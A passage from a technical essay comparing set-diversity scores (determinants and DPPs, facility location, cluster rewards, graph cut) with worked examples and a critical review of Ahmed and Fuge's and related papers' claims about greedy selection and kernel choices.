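Nehring and Puppe also distinguish two ideas of diversity that people mix together in ordinary speech. In the "absolute" conception, diversity is richness, and adding an object never reduces it, even if the object is a copy. In the "relative" conception, diversity is heterogeneity, and a set becomes less diverse as it fills up with near-copies of one object. Attribute counts follow the absolute conception, which is expressed mathematically as monotonicity.

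### Clusters, features and word counts

One way to keep a summary from repeating itself is to subtract a penalty for similar sentences. Maximum marginal relevance, a popular method, picks the sentence with the highest relevance to a query minus its similarity to the closest sentence already chosen. Lin and Bilmes (2011) show in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* that the method's gains diminish, but that the penalty makes the underlying function non-monotone. They therefore propose rewarding diversity instead.

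Their reward needs the pool divided into clusters *P*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P<sub>K</sub>*, and a non-negative number *r<sub>j</sub>* for the importance of each item:

$$R(S)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S\cap P_k} r_j}.$$

The square root reduces the gain from each further item in the same cluster. In Lin and Bilmes's example, a summary contains one sentence of importance 4, so its reward is 2. Adding a second sentence from the same cluster, with importance 9, would raise the reward to √13, or about 3.61. Adding a sentence of importance 4 from another cluster would raise it to 2 + 2 = 4, so the less important sentence is the better addition. The sentence from the first cluster would be better only if its importance were above 12.

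Ahmed and Fuge adapt this reward to design ideas. In their illustration, where every idea is worth 1, three ideas on one topic score √3 (about 1.73), two on one topic and one on another score 1 + √2 (about 2.41), and three on different topics score 3. The reward also responds to balance, which set cover ignores. Ten ideas split nine to one between two topics score 3 + 1 = 4, and ten split evenly score 2√5 (about 4.47), while a count of topics gives 2 in both cases. Neither score accounts for disparity between clusters, so two kinds of composting in separate clusters count as much as composting and a festival.

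The formula Ahmed and Fuge use behaves differently from their illustration. It defines an idea's importance as its total similarity to all the ideas in its cluster, up to a constant, so typical ideas count for more. But this total also grows with the size of the cluster. Suppose one cluster has 100 ideas and another has 4, and any two ideas in the same cluster have a similarity of 0.5. Each idea in the large cluster then has an importance of 50.5, and each in the small cluster has 2.5. The first idea from the large cluster adds 7.1 to the score, the second adds 2.9, and the first from the small cluster adds only 1.6. A second idea on the popular topic therefore raises the score more than any idea on the rare one. Ahmed and Fuge object that the results depend heavily on the number and accuracy of the clusters, and that an idea may not belong to just one cluster, which is partly why they chose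 the determinant for their experiments.

Feature-based functions remove the need for separate clusters. Each item *x* has a non-negative score *m<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) for every feature *u*, and the function is

$$f(S)=\sum_u w_u\,g\Big(\sum_{x\in S} m_u(x)\Big),$$

where *g* is a concave function, one whose slope never increases. Suppose that both composting schemes score 0.9 for waste and 0.1 for culture, and the festival scores 0.1 and 0.9. With *g* as the square root and equal weights, the two composting schemes get √1.8 + √0.2, about 1.79, while one of them with the festival gets √1 + √1 = 2.

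The choice of *g* determines how fast the returns diminish. If *g* is a straight line, the score is just a sum, with no preference for variety. If *g* stops rising at 1 and the feature scores are 0 or 1, the function is set cover, and a second item with the same feature adds nothing. The square root lies in between. Lin and Bilmes prove that applying a concave, non-decreasing function to a monotone submodular function gives another monotone submodular function, and so does adding such functions together. All three choices of *g* are covered by this rule.

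The same rule covers ROUGE-N, a standard automatic score for summaries. It compares a summary with one or more reference summaries that people have written, and measures what share of the references' *n*-grams, or runs of *n* words, the summary contains. If *c<sub>e</sub>*(*S*) is the number of times the *n*-gram *e* occurs in the summary *S*, and *r<sub>e,i</sub>* is the number of times it occurs in reference *i*, the score is

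$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_e \min\big(c_e(S),\,r_{e,i}\big)}{\sum_i\sum_e r_{e,i}}.$$

The denominator of ROUGE-N is fixed, and each term of the numerator is a count that stops rising at a cap, so Lin and Bilmes conclude that ROUGE-N is monotone and submodular. Take *n* = 1 and the reference "the city collects compost from homes". The sentence "the city sells compost" contains three of the reference's six words, so it scores 0.5 on its own. If the summary already contains "the city collects compost", the sentence adds nothing, because all three words are already there.

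ROUGE-N is itself monotone submodular, and Lin and Bilmes count this as evidence that such functions suit summarisation, since ROUGE-N correlates well with human judgements. The evidence is indirect. ROUGE-N shows diminishing returns because it caps each n-gram's count at the number in a reference, and it measures how close a summary is to what particular people wrote. Repetition doesn't lower the score directly. It hurts only because summaries have a length limit, so a repeated sentence takes the place of a useful one.

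### Facility location

Facility location needs neither clusters nor features, only similarities. It takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the customers are the items of a reference set *U*, and the warehouses are the members of the set *S*:

$$f(S)=\sum_{v\in U}\max_{a\in S} s(a,v).$$

Each item in the reference set *U* contributes its similarity to the closest member of *S*. Kaushal and colleagues note that *U* may be the pool from which *S* comes or a different collection, so the function can be used to check how well generated samples cover real data.

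The scores below use the four food ideas themselves as the reference set and count every similarity as 0 except the 0.61 between the composting schemes.

| Pair | Facility location | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| *Compost It!* and kerbside pickup | 2 | 0.63 |
| *Compost It!* and food festival | 2.61 | 1 |
| Food festival and online farming | 2 | 1 |

*Compost It!* and the festival each represent themselves fully, and *Compost It!* also represents kerbside pickup to degree 0.61. The festival and the online farm have nothing in common, but they score no better than the two composting schemes together because they leave both schemes unrepresented. Kaushal and colleagues explain that a score based only on differences within the set favours outliers, which represent little of the pool. A summary of what 606 people proposed should represent the common ideas, whereas someone looking for unusual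 inspiration may want the outliers.

A decomposition from Bilmes shows why facility location is submodular and connects it to attributes. Each reference item can be cut into slices according to which items are similar enough to cover each slice. *Compost It!* has two slices, one worth 0.61 that either composting scheme covers and one worth 0.39 that only *Compost It!* covers. The facility location score is the total value of the slices covered, so it is a weighted set cover.

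The square-root reward is also an attribute count. For three ideas on one topic, it equals the score when all three share an attribute worth 0.49, each pair shares one worth 0.10, and each idea has one of its own worth 0.32. Not every monotone submodular function has this form. For example, a feature-based function that counts items up to a maximum of two gives one, two and three items the values 1, 2 and 2, and writing it as an attribute count would require an attribute with a weight of −1. Nehring and Puppe's theory therefore supports a narrower class of scores than submodularity alone allows.

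Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, use facility location to choose training data for a language model. Each example is an instruction paired with a response, and the similarity between two examples is the cosine between their instruction embeddings. The method repeatedly adds the example with the highest weighted sum of quality and facility location gain. They applied it to five collections of between 15,000 and 1.3 million examples, selected between 1,000 and 10,000 from each, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the selected examples. Another model, trained on human preferences, then scored the trained model's answers.

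Adding facility location raised the average score by 1.5% compared with choosing by quality alone. For the tenth of test instructions with the worst answers, it raised the score in all five collections, by 5.2% on average, while scores for the best answers hardly changed. These results support the idea that a training set should cover the range of things people ask for, but they are weaker evidence that facility location measures diversity. To test that, Bukharin and colleagues extracted the main verb and noun of each instruction in 3,000-example selections from one collection. Selection by facility location gave more distinct verb–noun pairs than random selection did, and spread them more evenly, while selection by quality alone gave fewer pairs than random selection.

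### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Scoring a finished set only requires computing the function. Finding the best set of a given size in a large pool is much harder, and no known method does it in reasonable time for monotone submodular functions in general. Bukharin and colleagues, like most people who use these functions for selection, use greedy selection, which adds whichever item brings the largest gain and repeats until the set is full. This method can miss the best set. Suppose there are six concepts and three items, which cover concepts 1 to 3, concepts 4 to 6, and concepts 1, 2, 4 and 5. To choose two items, greedy selection starts with the third because it covers the most concepts, and ends with a set that covers five. The other two items together cover all six.

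A classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value, about 63%, if the function is submodular and monotone and gives the empty set 0. Bilmes gives a short proof. Let *V* be the value of the best set of *k* items. Adding all of those items to the current set would bring its value to at least *V*, because the function is monotone. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each item on its own sum to at least the remaining gap. At least one item therefore closes at least a *k*-th of the gap, and the greedy choice does no worse. The gap starts at *V* because the empty set has value 0, so after *k* steps it is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup>*V*, which is less than *V*/*e*.

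The guarantee is 75% of the optimum for two items and 65% for ten, and it approaches 63% as *k* grows. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee more for all such functions. These are worst-case figures. Kaushal and colleagues report that greedy solutions often reach 98% of the optimum in practice.

### The log-determinant

The logarithm of the determinant is also submodular. Adding an item increases the score by the logarithm of the item's squared height above the space spanned by the existing items. A larger set spans at least as much space, so the new item's height above it is the same or smaller. For three items with pairwise similarities of 0.3, the first adds 0, the second adds log 0.91 = −0.09, and the third adds log 0.86 = −0.15.

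The logarithm is necessary because the determinant alone is not submodular. If a set contains one item, adding a second item with a similarity of 0.9 to the first lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.19. If the set already contains two copies of the first item, adding the same second item leaves the determinant at 0. The determinant therefore falls less for the larger set, whereas a submodular function would fall by at least as much.

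The three gains above also show that the log-determinant is not monotone. When all the diagonal entries are 1, every item has length 1, so its height can't exceed 1 and adding it never raises the score. According to *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (Hemmi, Oki and colleagues, 2022), the log-determinant is monotone if the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is at least 1. With ones on the diagonal, the eigenvalues average 1, so this condition holds only if all of them equal 1 and no two items have anything in common. Quality can make gains positive by lengthening the arrows. If both composting schemes have a quality of 2, the log-determinant is 1.39 for one of them and 2.31 for both.

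Ahmed and Fuge rank the 606 food ideas by greedy selection. They state that the log-determinant is submodular and monotonic, and that greedy selection therefore has the best guarantee a fast method can offer. Their log-determinant is submodular but not monotonic, because their matrix contains plain cosine similarities, with ones on the diagonal and quality as a separate objective. Adding an idea therefore lowers the score whenever it resembles those already in the list. Earlier in the paper, they note that adding elements to a set decreases its determinant.

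No proof can extend the guarantee to negative scores, because 63% of a negative optimum is higher than the optimum itself. The three items with similarities of 0.3 have a log-determinant of −0.24, and 63% of that is −0.15. If they were the best set available, greedy selection would have to beat the optimum to meet the guarantee. The weaker guarantees for non-monotone functions have the same problem. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) mentions a modified greedy method that guarantees two fifths of the optimum for such functions, but two fifths of a negative optimum is also higher than the optimum.

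Greedy selection can fall well short of the best set, as in this example with four items. Items A and B have a similarity of 0. C and D each have a similarity of 0.1 with A and 0.77 with B, and their similarity with each other is 0.22. Ahmed and Fuge's procedure starts with the least similar pair, A and B, and whichever item it adds third, the determinant is 0.40. The set of A, C and D has a determinant of 0.94. The procedure does worse because B, though least similar to A, is similar to both C and D.

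Greedy selection may still work well on real data. Ahmed and Fuge found that their greedy ranking kept a higher determinant than maximum marginal relevance and 95% of 5,000 random orderings. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference* also cites several experiments in which greedy selection came close to the optimum. But comparing Ahmed and Fuge's ranking with random orderings and one rival method doesn't show how close it came to the best one, and the theorem doesn't show this in their case either.

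Adding the identity matrix before taking the determinant restores the 63% guarantee, since log det(*I* + *K*) is monotone and equals 0 for the empty set. But the guarantee then applies to log det(*I* + *K*), which can rank sets of the same size differently from log det(*K*). Hemmi and colleagues also warn that, even when the log-determinant is monotone, a guarantee for the logarithm does not carry over to the determinant. If the best set has a determinant of 100, a set with 63% of its logarithm may have a determinant of only about 18.

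## What each approach needs as input

The determinant takes a similarity matrix as input, whereas the coverage scores take clusters, concept tags or similarities to a reference set. Chen and Ahmed, citing the comparison by Ahmed and Fuge, favor DPPs as more flexible because a DPP needs only a valid similarity kernel, while submodular functions need a Euclidean space or clusters. In a Euclidean space, every item has a list of coordinates, and distances between items are measured in a straight line. If the claim were right, anyone whose items do not come as lists of numbers, such as sketches or diagrams, would have a strong reason to use a determinant.

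### Kernels for items without coordinates

Engineers often describe a design by a diagram of its functions, with arrows for the material or energy that passes between them. Such a diagram has no natural coordinates, but a graph kernel can still compare two diagrams, for example by counting the chains of connected functions that occur in both. The determinant can be computed directly from the kernel values. Ahmed and Fuge also suggest asking people which ideas are alike, and they try this on a small example.

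One person drew five sketches of a device that collects golf balls from a playing field and takes them to a storage area. In each of ten comparisons, a rater judged which of two sketches was more like a third. An algorithm placed the sketches in a plane so that their distances matched these judgments, and Ahmed and Fuge turned the distances into a similarity matrix. In the matrix, sketches 3 and 4 are alike, and each of the other three is unlike the rest. A rater also scored the quality of sketches 1 to 5 as 3, 2, 7, 8 and 6 out of ten.

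| Ranking | Order of the sketches |
|---|---|
| By quality | 4, 3, 5, 1, 2 |
| Compromise | 4, 5, 2, 1, 3 |
| By diversity | 2, 5, 1, 4, 3 |

The quality ranking puts the two similar sketches first. The compromise keeps the best sketch at the top and moves its near-copy to the end, without anyone having to describe a sketch in numbers.

Ten answers provide little information for building a kernel. Five sketches allow 30 possible questions, and the rater never had to say which sketches were closest to 4 or to 5. The answers also give only the order of some distances. Doubling every distance on the map would still satisfy all ten answers, but it would make the sketches less similar under any kernel with a fixed bandwidth. *Diversity and Novelty* (Ahmed, 2019), a dissertation that repeats the example, shows two visibly different maps of four items that satisfy the same answers.

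The map becomes more stable as raters give more answers. In another of the dissertation's experiments, raters compared ten sketches of milk frothers, and a map made from 30% of their answers had a median error below 10% relative to the map made from all of them. Randomly flipping a small share of the answers also changed the map little. But when four raters arranged the sketches by hand, their maps were often inconsistent with their own answers, so a kernel made from human judgement may depend on how raters are asked.

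The golf-ball example also weakens the contrast that Chen and Ahmed draw. The sketches had no coordinates at the start, but the algorithm placed each one in a plane, which is a Euclidean space. A clustering algorithm could have used the same positions.

### Submodular scores that need no clusters

Ahmed and Fuge made a narrower claim than Chen and Ahmed. They compared DPPs with one submodular function, the cluster reward, which adds up the square roots of the totals in each cluster. The reward's formula takes a cluster label for each item and the same similarity matrix as the determinant, so it doesn't need a Euclidean space. Some clustering algorithms, such as spectral clustering, can find the labels from the similarity matrix alone, but the popular k-means algorithm needs coordinates because it averages the positions of a cluster's members. Cluster inertia, one of the scores that Su and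 colleagues survey, also needs coordinates because it runs k-means and adds up the squared distances from the items to the centres of their clusters.

Chen and Ahmed extended the statement to submodular functions in general, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Facility location, which adds up each reference item's similarity to the closest member of the set, needs neither clusters nor coordinates. Bilmes lists this as an advantage, since the function needs only a table of non-negative similarities. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) has an even looser requirement, allowing a table with any number of rows (customers) and columns (possible locations) and any non-negative numbers as entries.

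Suppose three people rate how useful they find three of the food ideas, from 0 to 10.

| | *Compost It!* | Kerbside pickup | Food festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gardener** | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| **Cook** | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| **Parent** | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Facility location scores the pair of *Compost It!* and the festival at 9 + 9 + 6 = 24, and the pair of composting schemes at 9 + 3 + 6 = 18. There are no ratings of how similar the ideas are to each other, so one would have to turn the existing ratings into a similarity matrix before using a determinant.

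The table doesn't need to be symmetric or have non-negative eigenvalues for the function to be submodular. For one person, a new idea adds the amount by which its rating exceeds the best rating already in the set, or nothing if it is lower. Enlarging the set can't lower its best rating, so the new idea then adds the same amount or less. The same holds for the sum over all the people.

Facility location can therefore use human ratings that the determinant cannot. The earlier ratings of 0.9 for A and B, 0.9 for B and C, and 0 for A and C give a matrix with a negative determinant, which has no logarithm and cannot be a squared volume. With the three items as the reference set, facility location gives B a score of 2.8 and A or C a score of 1.9, so B is the best single representative, as expected.

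The determinant accepts negative similarities, which cosines can produce, but facility location may stop being submodular with them. For example, if there is a single reference item and a new item has similarity −0.2 to it, adding the new item to an empty set lowers the score from 0 to −0.2. Adding it to a set that already covers the reference item changes nothing. The gain rises as the set grows, which violates submodularity. Replacing negative cosines with 0 avoids this problem, but it treats opposite items as merely unrelated.

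Graph cut is another submodular score that needs only similarities. It adds up the similarity of the set's members to everything in the pool, then subtracts a weight times the members' similarity to one another. For the four food ideas, with a weight of 1, the two composting schemes score 0, *Compost It!* with the festival scores 0.61, and the festival with the online farm scores 0. Facility location ranks the three pairs in the same order. Bilmes points out that if one item in the pool resembles many others, graph cut may favour items just because they resemble that one.

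The log-determinant is submodular, so any input requirement for submodular functions also applies to it. *Understanding Submodular Information Measure Based Objectives for Representation Learning* (2026) lists graph cut, facility location and the log-determinant as three submodular functions of one similarity matrix. The useful distinction is between particular scores, and Ahmed's dissertation comes closer to it than the PaDGAN paper does. The dissertation lists an assumption of DPP ranking: the ideas can be represented in a vector space, or at least a similarity kernel can be found for them.

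### The space inside a kernel

Having a valid kernel also amounts to having the items in a Euclidean space, because one can compute their coordinates from the similarity matrix alone. For example, if three items each have a similarity of 1 with themselves and 0.3 with each other, we can put the first at (1, 0, 0). The second must have a length of 1 and an inner product of 0.3 with the first, so we can put it at (0.3, 0.954, 0). The third must have a length of 1 and an inner product of 0.3 with each of the other two, so we can put it at (0.3, 0.220, 0.928).

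The heights that determine the volume in these coordinates are 1, 0.954 and 0.928, and the square of their product is the determinant of the three items, 0.784. Computers usually find the determinant of such a matrix this way, using Cholesky factorisation, which also produces Euclidean coordinates for the items. Two items with similarity *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart, about 1.18 here. One could run k-means on these coordinates.

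A kernel has a practical advantage. A person who has a good kernel for diagrams does not need to choose coordinates, because the kernel defines them implicitly. PaDGAN does not use this advantage, because Chen and Ahmed represent each design as a vector from the outset and compute the kernel from the vectors.

In exchange for this convenience, the matrix must be positive semidefinite. Ahmed and Fuge call this condition mild and easy to verify. It is easy to verify, but a table of human ratings that fails the check needs a repair, and the repair affects the score. One simple method adds a constant to every diagonal entry and then rescales the matrix to bring the diagonal back to 1. For the ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, adding 0.28 is just enough. The two high similarities drop to 0.70, and the determinant is 0.011. If one adds 0.5 to be safe, they drop to 0.6, and the determinant is 0.28. The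 two scores differ by a factor of 25, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either constant.

### Bandwidth as a hidden choice

The cluster reward usually requires choosing the number of clusters. The determinant avoids that choice, but with an RBF kernel it requires choosing a bandwidth, which sets how far apart two items must be before they count as different. The bandwidth affects the determinants of the two earlier example sets, the evenly spaced designs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the two close pairs at 0, 0.1, 9.9 and 10, as follows.

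| Bandwidth | Evenly spaced set | Two close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |

With a very narrow bandwidth, even designs 0.1 apart have a similarity of almost 0, so both sets get the highest possible score. At a bandwidth of 1, the designs in each close pair have a similarity of nearly 1, and the evenly spaced set scores about 1,800 times higher than the set with close pairs. At 10, all similarities are above 0.6 and both determinants are tiny, but the set with close pairs scores about 26 times higher. The determinant thus behaves like a measure of uniformity at a moderate bandwidth and more like a measure of spread at a wide one.

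The score still distinguishes between sets when the kernel is almost flat. *Determinantal Point Processes in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Tremblay and colleagues, 2020; later version 2021) explains that for sets of a fixed size the determinants all go to 0, but at different speeds, so their ratios stay meaningful. For points on a line and a smooth kernel such as the RBF, the determinant ends up proportional to the squared product of the distances between every two points. That square is 144 for the evenly spaced set and about 9,200 for the other, because the four large distances between its two close pairs more than make up for the small distances within them.

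Barthelmé and colleagues conclude that there are useful DPPs with no bandwidth to set. But their wide-bandwidth limit depends mostly on how smooth the kernel is, so the user still has to choose that smoothness. The exponential kernel, exp(−*d*/σ), has a sharp peak at distance 0, where the RBF kernel is rounded. With the exponential kernel and points on a line, the determinant at very wide bandwidths is proportional to the product of the gaps between neighbours. This product is 1 for the evenly spaced set and 0.1 × 9.8 × 0.1 = 0.098 for the two close pairs. In this limit, the evenly spaced set scores about ten times higher than the close pairs with the exponential kernel but 64 times lower with the RBF kernel. Neither ratio depends on the bandwidth.

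Facility location has the same problem if its similarities come from an RBF kernel. With a very narrow bandwidth, a reference item counts as covered only if the set contains that exact item, while with a very wide one, any single item covers everything. Cosine similarity has no bandwidth, but the choice of embedding has a similar effect because it determines how far apart typical items lie. Studies seldom vary these settings. Su and colleagues, for instance, used only one value for each measure's settings and acknowledge that other values might change their rankings.

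### Something to cover

The more important difference between the two kinds of score, which Chen and Ahmed do not mention, is that a determinant can be computed from a set on its own, but facility location also needs a reference set. The generated set cannot usefully serve as its own reference, because each item's closest match would be itself, with the maximum similarity of 1. Each item would contribute 1 to the score, so ten copies of *Compost It!* and ten unrelated ideas would both score 10.

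A user who compares several generators could use their pooled output as the reference. Suppose one generator produces the two composting schemes and another produces the festival and the online farm. With all four ideas as the reference, each generator scores 2. If a third generator then adds two more composting schemes, each with a similarity of 0.6 to the first two schemes and 0 to the festival and the farm, the first generator's score rises to 3.2 and the second's stays at 2. The first generator's score rises only because the third also produced composting schemes, since neither of the first two has changed its output. The determinants of the first two sets stay at 0.63 and 1, whatever the third generator produces.

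Other submodular scores depend on a reference to different degrees. If a set is its own pool, graph cut with a weight of 1 always gives a score of 0, because the two sums cancel. With a weight of 2, the score is minus the total similarity among the members, which is a usable measure of redundancy. Counting concepts needs no reference items, but it does need tags, and someone has to decide which concepts to tag. The cluster reward needs clusters, which normally come from a larger pool.

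The determinant can take a reference but does not need one. *A Unified Framework for Generic, Query-Focused, Privacy Preserving and Update Summarization* (2020) includes a score for summaries that should answer a reader's query. It adds the log-determinants of the summary and the query, then subtracts the log-determinant of the two together. The result is 0 if they have nothing in common and grows with what they share. If kerbside pickup is the query, the set of *Compost It!* and the festival scores 0.47, and the set of the festival and the online farm scores 0. This score rewards relevance to the query, so it does not measure the same thing as the plain determinant.

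### Ahmed and Fuge's comparison

Ahmed and Fuge supported their preference for DPPs with an experiment on 500 points in a plane, which form 15 clusters. The true clusters were known because other researchers had used the points to compare clustering algorithms. Ahmed and Fuge called a set diverse if its points came from many clusters, and measured this by Shannon entropy, which is higher when the points spread evenly over more clusters. They made two sets of eight points. According to the paper, Set 1 has points in seven clusters and Set 2 in five.

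The determinant and the cluster reward used the same RBF kernel, and the cluster reward also used six different groupings of the points. One was the true clustering. Four came from spectral clustering, which divides the points where similarities between groups are weak and needs the number of clusters in advance. The last came from affinity propagation, which doesn't need the number in advance and produced 37 clusters.

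| Score | Set 1 | Set 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the true clusters | 1.91 | 1.73 | Set 1 |
| Determinant | 0.0611 | 0.000185 | Set 1 |
| Cluster reward, 15 true clusters | 0.3289 | 0.3043 | Set 1 |
| Cluster reward, 5 spectral clusters | 0.2201 | 0.2123 | Set 1 |
| Cluster reward, 10 spectral clusters | 0.2824 | 0.3043 | Set 2 |
| Cluster reward, 15 spectral clusters | 0.2989 | 0.3043 | Set 2 |
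| Cluster reward, 20 spectral clusters | 0.3289 | 0.3043 | Set 1 |
| Cluster reward, 37 clusters from affinity propagation | 0.3289 | 0.3043 | Set 1 |

The reported entropy of 1.73 for Set 2 is too high for eight points in five clusters, where the maximum is 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. It fits six clusters, two of which hold two points each. Set 1 is still more diverse by entropy.

The determinant ranks the two sets correctly, and by a wide margin. The cluster reward reverses the order with both 10 and 15 spectral clusters, although 15 is the true number. Knowing the number of clusters is therefore not enough, because an algorithm may draw the boundaries in the wrong places. Set 2 scores the same with 10 or 15 spectral clusters as with the true ones, so the reversal comes from a drop in Set 1's score. The algorithm probably merged some of the true clusters that Set 1 draws from.

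This is a weakness of the cluster reward, but the test was uneven. Ahmed and Fuge tried six groupings for the cluster reward but reported only one kernel for the determinant. They call the DPP method "parameter-less" and do not report the bandwidth. The points' coordinates run into the hundreds of thousands, so at a bandwidth of 1 all the similarities would have been practically 0 and both determinants would have been 1. To get the values they reported, they must have either matched the bandwidth to the scale of the data or rescaled the points first, which amounts to the same choice. A fairer test would have varied the bandwidth as widely as the number of clusters.

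Comparing one pair of sets gives little evidence, so they also tested sets of every size from 2 to 20. At each size, they drew 1,000 random sets, split them into 500 pairs, and recorded how often each score ranked the two sets in the same order as entropy did. The cluster reward did best with the 15 true clusters and no better than chance with five. The determinant did about as well as the cluster reward did with the 37 clusters from affinity propagation.

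Ahmed and Fuge conclude that DPPs are the more robust choice when the clusters are unknown. Their results support this when the alternative is a poor guess at the number of clusters, but not when it is affinity propagation, which did about as well as the determinant without using the true clusters. The advantage of the true clustering also means little, because the cluster reward then used the same labels that defined the right answer.

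The test is also limited because entropy ignores how far apart the clusters are, so a determinant that prefers distant clusters to neighbouring ones can score lower for doing so. Ties are another problem for the smallest sets. If the 15 clusters are of similar size, two random points fall into different clusters 14 times out of 15, so two sets of two points have equal entropy in about 88% of comparisons. Ahmed and Fuge do not explain how they counted ties.

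### Inputs, assumptions and failures

For a new problem, the choice of score depends largely on which inputs are available and which assumptions are easiest to defend.

| Score | Input | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant or log-determinant | Similarity matrix of the set | The matrix is positive semidefinite, and its bandwidth or embedding suits the items | All sets look alike at a very narrow bandwidth, and the order can reverse at a wide one |
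| Cluster reward | A cluster label and an importance for each item | Each item belongs to one cluster, and all clusters are equally different | Wrong clusters can reverse the order of two sets |
| Concept count or weighted set cover | Concept tags, and weights if some concepts matter more | The list of concepts includes every difference that matters | Two different ideas with the same tags count as one |
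| Feature-based function | Non-negative feature scores and a concave function | The features are on comparable scales | If the function is almost straight, the score rewards quantity more than variety |
| Facility location | Non-negative similarities to a reference set | The reference set contains what the items should cover | The score equals the set's size if the set is its own reference |
| Graph cut | Non-negative similarities within the set and to a pool, and a weight for redundancy | The weight balances representation against redundancy | One item that resembles many others can dominate the choice |
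| Cluster inertia | Coordinates and a number of clusters | Straight-line distances are meaningful | The result can change with the random starting point of k-means |

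## Set size, scale and duplicates

Ten ideas that all have a similarity of 0.3 with one another have a determinant of 0.15. Three ideas, two of them near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 and the third unrelated to both, have a determinant of 0.19. Most people would call the ten ideas more diverse, but they score lower because each added item multiplies the determinant by a number below 1. Duplicates within a set and the scale of the kernel can also distort the comparison. Every common fix either adds a setting to choose or gives up a useful property of the score.

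### Duplicates and rank

An exact duplicate makes the determinant 0, so a hundred different stories plus a copy of one of them score the same as 101 copies of a single story. The log-determinant is −∞ for both.

Under a cosine kernel, any set with more embeddings than each embedding has entries gets a determinant of 0, even without duplicates, just as three arrows in a plane span no volume. Su and colleagues use an embedding model that produces 384 numbers per text, so any 385 texts have a determinant of 0, however different they are. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, ran into this limit when selecting thousands of examples for teaching a language model to follow instructions. They switched to an RBF kernel, which has no such limit. But an RBF kernel gives a text and its copy a similarity of 1 at any bandwidth,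 so a single duplicate still makes the determinant 0.

The usual remedy for both problems is to add a small number ε to every diagonal entry and compute log det(*K* + ε*I*). This raises every eigenvalue by ε, so none is 0. For two identical items, the eigenvalues become 2 + ε and ε, and the score is about −13.1 with ε = 10<sup>−6</sup> and −6.2 with ε = 10<sup>−3</sup>. Two unrelated items score almost exactly 0 either way, so the penalty for a copy depends almost entirely on ε.

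The choice of ε can change which of two sets of the same size scores as more diverse. This can happen when one set has an exact duplicate pair and two unrelated items, and the other has two pairs of near-copies, each pair with a similarity of 0.999.

| ε | One exact duplicate pair, two unrelated items | Two pairs of near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | −13.1 | −12.4 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | −6.2 | −11.0 |

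With the smaller ε, the exact duplicate lowers the score more than two near-copies do. With the larger ε, a near-copy lowers the score almost as much as a duplicate, so the set with two near-copies scores lower. In effect, ε sets how close two items must be to count as copies.

With large sets, ε can account for nearly the whole score. Su and colleagues compute log det(*K* + ε*I*) with ε = 10<sup>−6</sup> for sets of 10,000 texts. With 384 dimensions, at least 9,616 of the 10,000 eigenvalues equal ε, and together they contribute about −132,850. The other 384 eigenvalues can raise the total by at most about 1,250, when the texts spread evenly over all dimensions. This constant does not affect their comparisons, because all their sets have 10,000 texts, but it would invalidate comparisons between sets of different sizes. A set of 9,000 texts pointing in only ten directions would score about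 −124,100, well above the −131,600 of 10,000 perfectly spread texts.

Some systems add a second safeguard. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a training method that credits each of an agent's attempts at a task with what it adds to the group's determinant. It uses an RBF kernel with ε = 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the determinant is still 10<sup>−10</sup> or less, the method replaces it with one minus the average similarity. Three identical attempts have a determinant of about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is above this threshold, but four have about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is below it. The most repetitive groups therefore get their credit from a different kind of measure than the rest.

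### Repairs for size

If every pair in a set of *n* items has the same similarity *s*, the determinant is (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*). With *s* = 0.3, the determinant shrinks quickly as the set grows, even though the items are no more alike.

| Number of items | Determinant | *n*-th root |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 0.73 |
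| 1,000 | 5 × 10<sup>−153</sup> | 0.70 |

The last column shows the correction that Ahmed and Fuge use, det(*L*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues, or the squared side of a cube with the same volume as the slanted box. It puts sets of very different sizes on one scale, but it still falls as the set grows, from 0.92 towards 0.7 in the table, so a comparison between 10 items and 100 still favours the smaller set. A set with a duplicate still scores 0, because any root of 0 is 0.

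The root is not submodular either. Adding an item to a set that contains only a near-copy of it, with similarity 0.9, lowers the root from 1 to 0.44. If the set also contains two unrelated items, the root falls only from 1 to 0.66. Submodularity requires the loss to be at least as large for the larger set.

Ahmed and Fuge wanted to score ranked lists, where a reader may stop at any point. For this they add up the logarithms of the determinants as the list grows and divide each by the length so far:

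$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\log\det(L_{S(k)})}{k},$$

where *S*(*k*) contains the first *k* items. The list of *Compost It!*, the festival and kerbside pickup scores −0.16, because the two composting schemes meet only at the third place. With kerbside pickup in second place, the score is −0.39. In a list of 606 otherwise unrelated ideas, a near-copy at place 2 costs about three times as much as one at place 100, so the score mostly reflects the top of the list. Ahmed and Fuge see a practical benefit in this. Far enough down the list, the order hardly affects diversity, and one can simply sort the remaining ideas by quality.

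This score can be used to compare different orders of the same items, but not lists of different lengths, because a longer list adds more terms and, with ones on the diagonal, no term can be positive. A duplicate anywhere in the list makes the total −∞.

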